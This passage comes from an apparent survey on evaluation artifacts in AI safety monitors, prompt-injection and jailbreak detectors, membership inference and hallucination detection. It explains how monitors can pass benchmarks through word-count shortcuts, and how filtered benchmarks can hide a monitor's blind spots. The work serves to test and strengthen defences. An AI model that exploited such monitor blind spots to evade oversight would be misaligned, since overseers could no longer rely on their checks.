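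CaptureGuard's near-perfect scores don't show that it understands context. In CAPTURE's training data, trigger words are a sign of a *harmless* prompt, and a word counter could learn that as easily as the opposite, though Kholkar and Ahuja did not test one. CaptureGuard did much worse on other benchmarks, with 79.0% accuracy on NotInject and 54.8% on BIPIA's injections. The makers of such a benchmark could make it harder to pass by counting words if they put trigger words in half of the attacks and half of the harmless prompts, then tested a word-count baseline on the result.

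### Filtering out the easy examples

Rather than write new examples, researchers can delete those that a weak model classifies correctly. AFLite, an algorithm from *WinoGrande* (2019), does this automatically. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on a tenth of the training data, set that tenth aside, and used the model to turn every remaining example into a vector. They then repeatedly split these examples at random, trained a linear classifier on one part and tested it on the rest. This gave each example i a predictability score:

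p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i while it was held out

AFLite uses a linear classifier to score how predictable each example is, removes the most predictable ones, rescores the rest, and repeats until too few examples score above a chosen limit. On SNLI, it kept 182,000 of 550,000 examples, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. The classifier uses a neural network's features, so AFLite removes more than lexical clues. To remove only lexical clues, a benchmark builder could run the same procedure with word counts.

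Training on the filtered data also improved RoBERTa's scores on HANS, a test set where clues such as a large overlap in words between the two sentences point to the wrong answer. The model scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% on the three parts of HANS after training on the filtered data, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. On most other tests, the two versions scored within three points of each other.

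However, an example can be easy because it is typical rather than because it contains an artifact, so filtering can discard legitimate examples of skills that the task requires and the weak model already has. A filtered jailbreak benchmark might contain no plain requests for bomb-making instructions, since a word counter catches those. A monitor that missed every such request could then score well. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), by Bowman and Dahl, accepts the concerns behind filtering but argues that benchmark makers should address them directly, with valid, consistently labelled and sufficiently large tests.

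Mislabelled examples are also hard to predict, so filtering may increase their share of the benchmark. The filter also selects examples that one model gets wrong, so it tends to exaggerate the weaknesses of similar models. The hostile arguments in SoftHateBench raise the same difficulty.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A classifier with thousands of features and few examples can seem to find a pattern where there is none. To check for this, researchers shuffle the labels at random, retrain the classifier and see how well it does. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did this for one of their probes, and its average AUC fell to 0.502. That rules out luck as an explanation for the probe's original score of 0.729. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any dataset artifacts, so a classifier that relied entirely on an artifact would pass the check too.

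Shuffling labels within a topic is more informative. The experiment on reasoning traces described earlier did this by shuffling labels among responses to the same prompt, and topic explained most of the small signal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when researchers insert it elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state is. When the researchers shuffled labels among states from the same position, AUC fell by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so the original probes had evidently used more than position.

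The equivalent for a safety monitor is to shuffle the labels within each source dataset. The remaining score is what the monitor could get from recognising the source. The method only controls for groupings the researcher has thought of, and it cannot remove a clue that varies within a group. If one person wrote all the attacks in a dataset and another wrote all the harmless prompts, shuffling within that dataset removes the link between writing style and label along with the real signal.

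Control tasks address a different worry, which is that a probe may succeed by memorising instead of by reading information already present in the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech. For the control, every distinct word gets an arbitrary part of speech, so a probe can learn the task only by memorising words. They define

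selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones of similar accuracy, which is one argument for keeping probes simple.

A safety probe can be highly selective without detecting harm. If all the attacks in a dataset are commands and all the harmless prompts are questions, the activations encode that difference, and a probe that detects it will be highly selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property in question, which is too strong a conclusion for a safety probe.

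Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real one. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, which contradicts the researchers' other evidence. They question the assumption that activations cannot contain the answer to a random task. Activations usually reveal which word the model is processing, and a probe needs only that to look up an arbitrary label.

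### Training on what the word counter misses

Instead of changing the data, researchers can give the deep model less reason to learn from words. One method, a product of experts, first trains a word counter and freezes it. During training, it multiplies the probabilities from the word counter and the deep model and rescales them to add up to one. For two classes, this amounts to adding their log-odds:

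combined log-odds = word counter's log-odds + deep model's log-odds

Only the deep model learns from the combined errors. Suppose a prompt is an attack, and the word counter gives that a probability of 0.98 while the untrained deep model gives it 0.50. The combined probability is 0.98, so the error is 0.02. Without the word counter, the error would be 0.50, and the deep model's correction would be 25 times as large. If the word counter gives the attack a probability of only 0.10, the combined error is 0.90. The deep model therefore learns mostly from texts that the word counter gets wrong. After training, the researchers discard the word counter and test the deep model alone.

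Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer studied such methods in 2019 on language inference and other tasks. Their models did better on test data where the usual clues were misleading, but often slightly worse on data like the training data. This loss is expected because the deep model no longer uses clues that still work there. An operator whose traffic resembles the training data could keep the word counter and use the combined score.

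The method also measures what the deep model can add to word counts. In the reasoning-trace experiment, ModernBERT scored at chance after this kind of training, so it had learned nothing useful beyond them.

A low score of this kind can also have other causes. If the word counter has memorised the training set, the deep model has almost no errors to learn from, so the prediction for each text should come from a version of the word counter that was not trained on that text. The method also discourages the deep model from using words such as "disregard" that are real evidence of an attack, and it does not remove shortcuts that the word counter cannot detect, such as a template's word order.

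### The baseline that changed membership inference

Membership inference is the task of telling whether a text was in a model's training data. People use it to look for copyrighted books in training sets, or to check whether a model was trained on a test used to evaluate it. Since most companies don't publish their training data, researchers have often built their own sets of likely members and non-members.

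Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets with "blind" baselines, which use only the texts and not the model. The baselines beat the best published attack on all eight, although a method without access to the model should do no better than chance. The table gives five of the results in percent.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
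|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Recall at 5% FPR | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| LAION-MI | Recall at 1% FPR | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Gutenberg | Recall at 1% FPR | 18.8 | 55.1 |

In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are from after 2023, so a bag of words could tell them apart by subject. Checking the latest date in each text was enough to give a recall of 52.3%. Narrowing the gap to a month did not fully solve the problem. Papers posted to arXiv in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times more likely than those posted in February to contain "GPT-4" or a label for submissions to a particular conference.

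Other differences were harder to foresee. In LAION-MI, a set of image captions, the non-members were translated into English, and captions were then selected to make members and non-members hard to tell apart on average. But some members contained stray Russian letters, which the translation software hardly ever produced. The Gutenberg books differed in their prefaces, where web links had changed from ".htm" to ".html".

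Two of the baselines' wins are less clear than they look in the table. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books entirely in either the training or the test data, the baseline's AUC on BookMIA fell to 80.3%, below the best attack. Without the Gutenberg prefaces, its recall was 16.6%, also slightly below the best attack. The baselines also trained on labelled members and non-members, which many attacks do not need. But they were only meant to show that membership in these datasets could be predicted without the model, and these lower scores are still far above chance.

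Das and colleagues conclude that the existing evaluations provide no evidence about whether models leak their training data. But the baselines show only that the attacks *could* have scored well without detecting membership. Other researchers had removed the difference in dates and found that some attacks then failed, so the attacks probably did benefit from it.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges the flaws in WikiMIA and its successors but still uses them, because there are few alternatives for models with secret training data. Other researchers tested how well attacks work on clean data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper trained many reference models to run one of the strongest known attacks. It worked, but its AUC stayed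 below 0.7 in practical settings.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of a model's training data to get comparable texts. Developers shuffle this data, so the texts just before and after any point in training differ only by chance. The researchers took a saved copy of a model from partway through training and counted the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members. They checked this split with four kinds of text features and three kinds of classifier, and the best word-count baseline had an AUC of 0.505. None of the six attacks they tested on Pythia models did significantly better than chance.

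*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a search algorithm to choose members whose word frequencies, and where possible dates, were closest to those of the non-members. Word counts then had an average AUC of 0.50, and the best attacks reached 0.68. The best simple attack that used no labelled examples scored 0.59 on ordinary pre-training data and 0.78 on data from a later training stage, which included curated mathematics problems. Deliberately mismatching the groups shifted some attacks' AUCs by as much as 0.42.

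Even the 0.68 may be slightly too high. Shi and colleagues excluded non-members that shared many 13-word sequences with the training data, but members can contain passages that are common on the web. A model would predict such passages easily even if it had not trained on that copy. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for using a similar filter, after which a bag of words reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some splits.

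Safety researchers can copy the baselines used in membership inference, but not its cleanest solution, random assignment. Membership depends on whether a model was trained on a text, so a random shuffle can decide it after the text is written. Harmfulness is part of the text itself, so nobody can assign it at random. Makers of safety benchmarks therefore have to rely on matching harmful texts with similar harmless ones, which may always leave some difference they have not thought of.

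### Answer length and hallucinations

Comparisons with baselines such as answer length have also cast doubt on progress in hallucination detection. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares several detectors on three sets of factual questions, using answers from a Llama and a Mistral model. The table gives average AUCs, with a language model judging which answers were wrong.

| Signal | Llama | Mistral |
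|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its answer) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (how much their activations differ) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of repeated answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Length beat some detectors, but never the best one. Eigenscore may largely measure length, since its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) similarly reports that response length works fairly well for models that answer questions about images.

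Some of the apparent progress in detecting hallucinations came from the labels. Many earlier studies counted an answer as a hallucination if it scored below 0.3 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens almost always score below that, even when they are correct, so a detector that responds to length appears to catch hallucinations. When a language model judged the answers instead of ROUGE, perplexity's AUC for Mistral on one dataset fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Human annotators agreed with the language model far more than with ROUGE.

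However, length is only partly an artifact. Wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels, perhaps because a model that makes one mistake goes on to elaborate on it. An operator could reasonably use length as a warning sign, but not as a check of the facts.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the usual HaluEval test format gives the model both the correct and the false answer in the prompt, so a probe on its activations can pick up differences between the two texts. When they had the model write its own answers instead, the AUC of their probe, DRIFT, fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This drop is more convincing evidence of the artifact than the 0.98 from their overlap measure, because that measure needs the reference answer, which a deployed detector would not have.

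The paper describes HaluBench's answers as freely generated, and DRIFT and an older probe both reached an AUC of 0.91 on it. The text and figures treat this dataset as free of the artifact, with the overlap measure at chance, but the main results table gives that measure an AUC of 0.77. The probes still seem to detect something more than overlap, but their margin over it is 0.14, rather than the 0.41 it would be if overlap were at chance.
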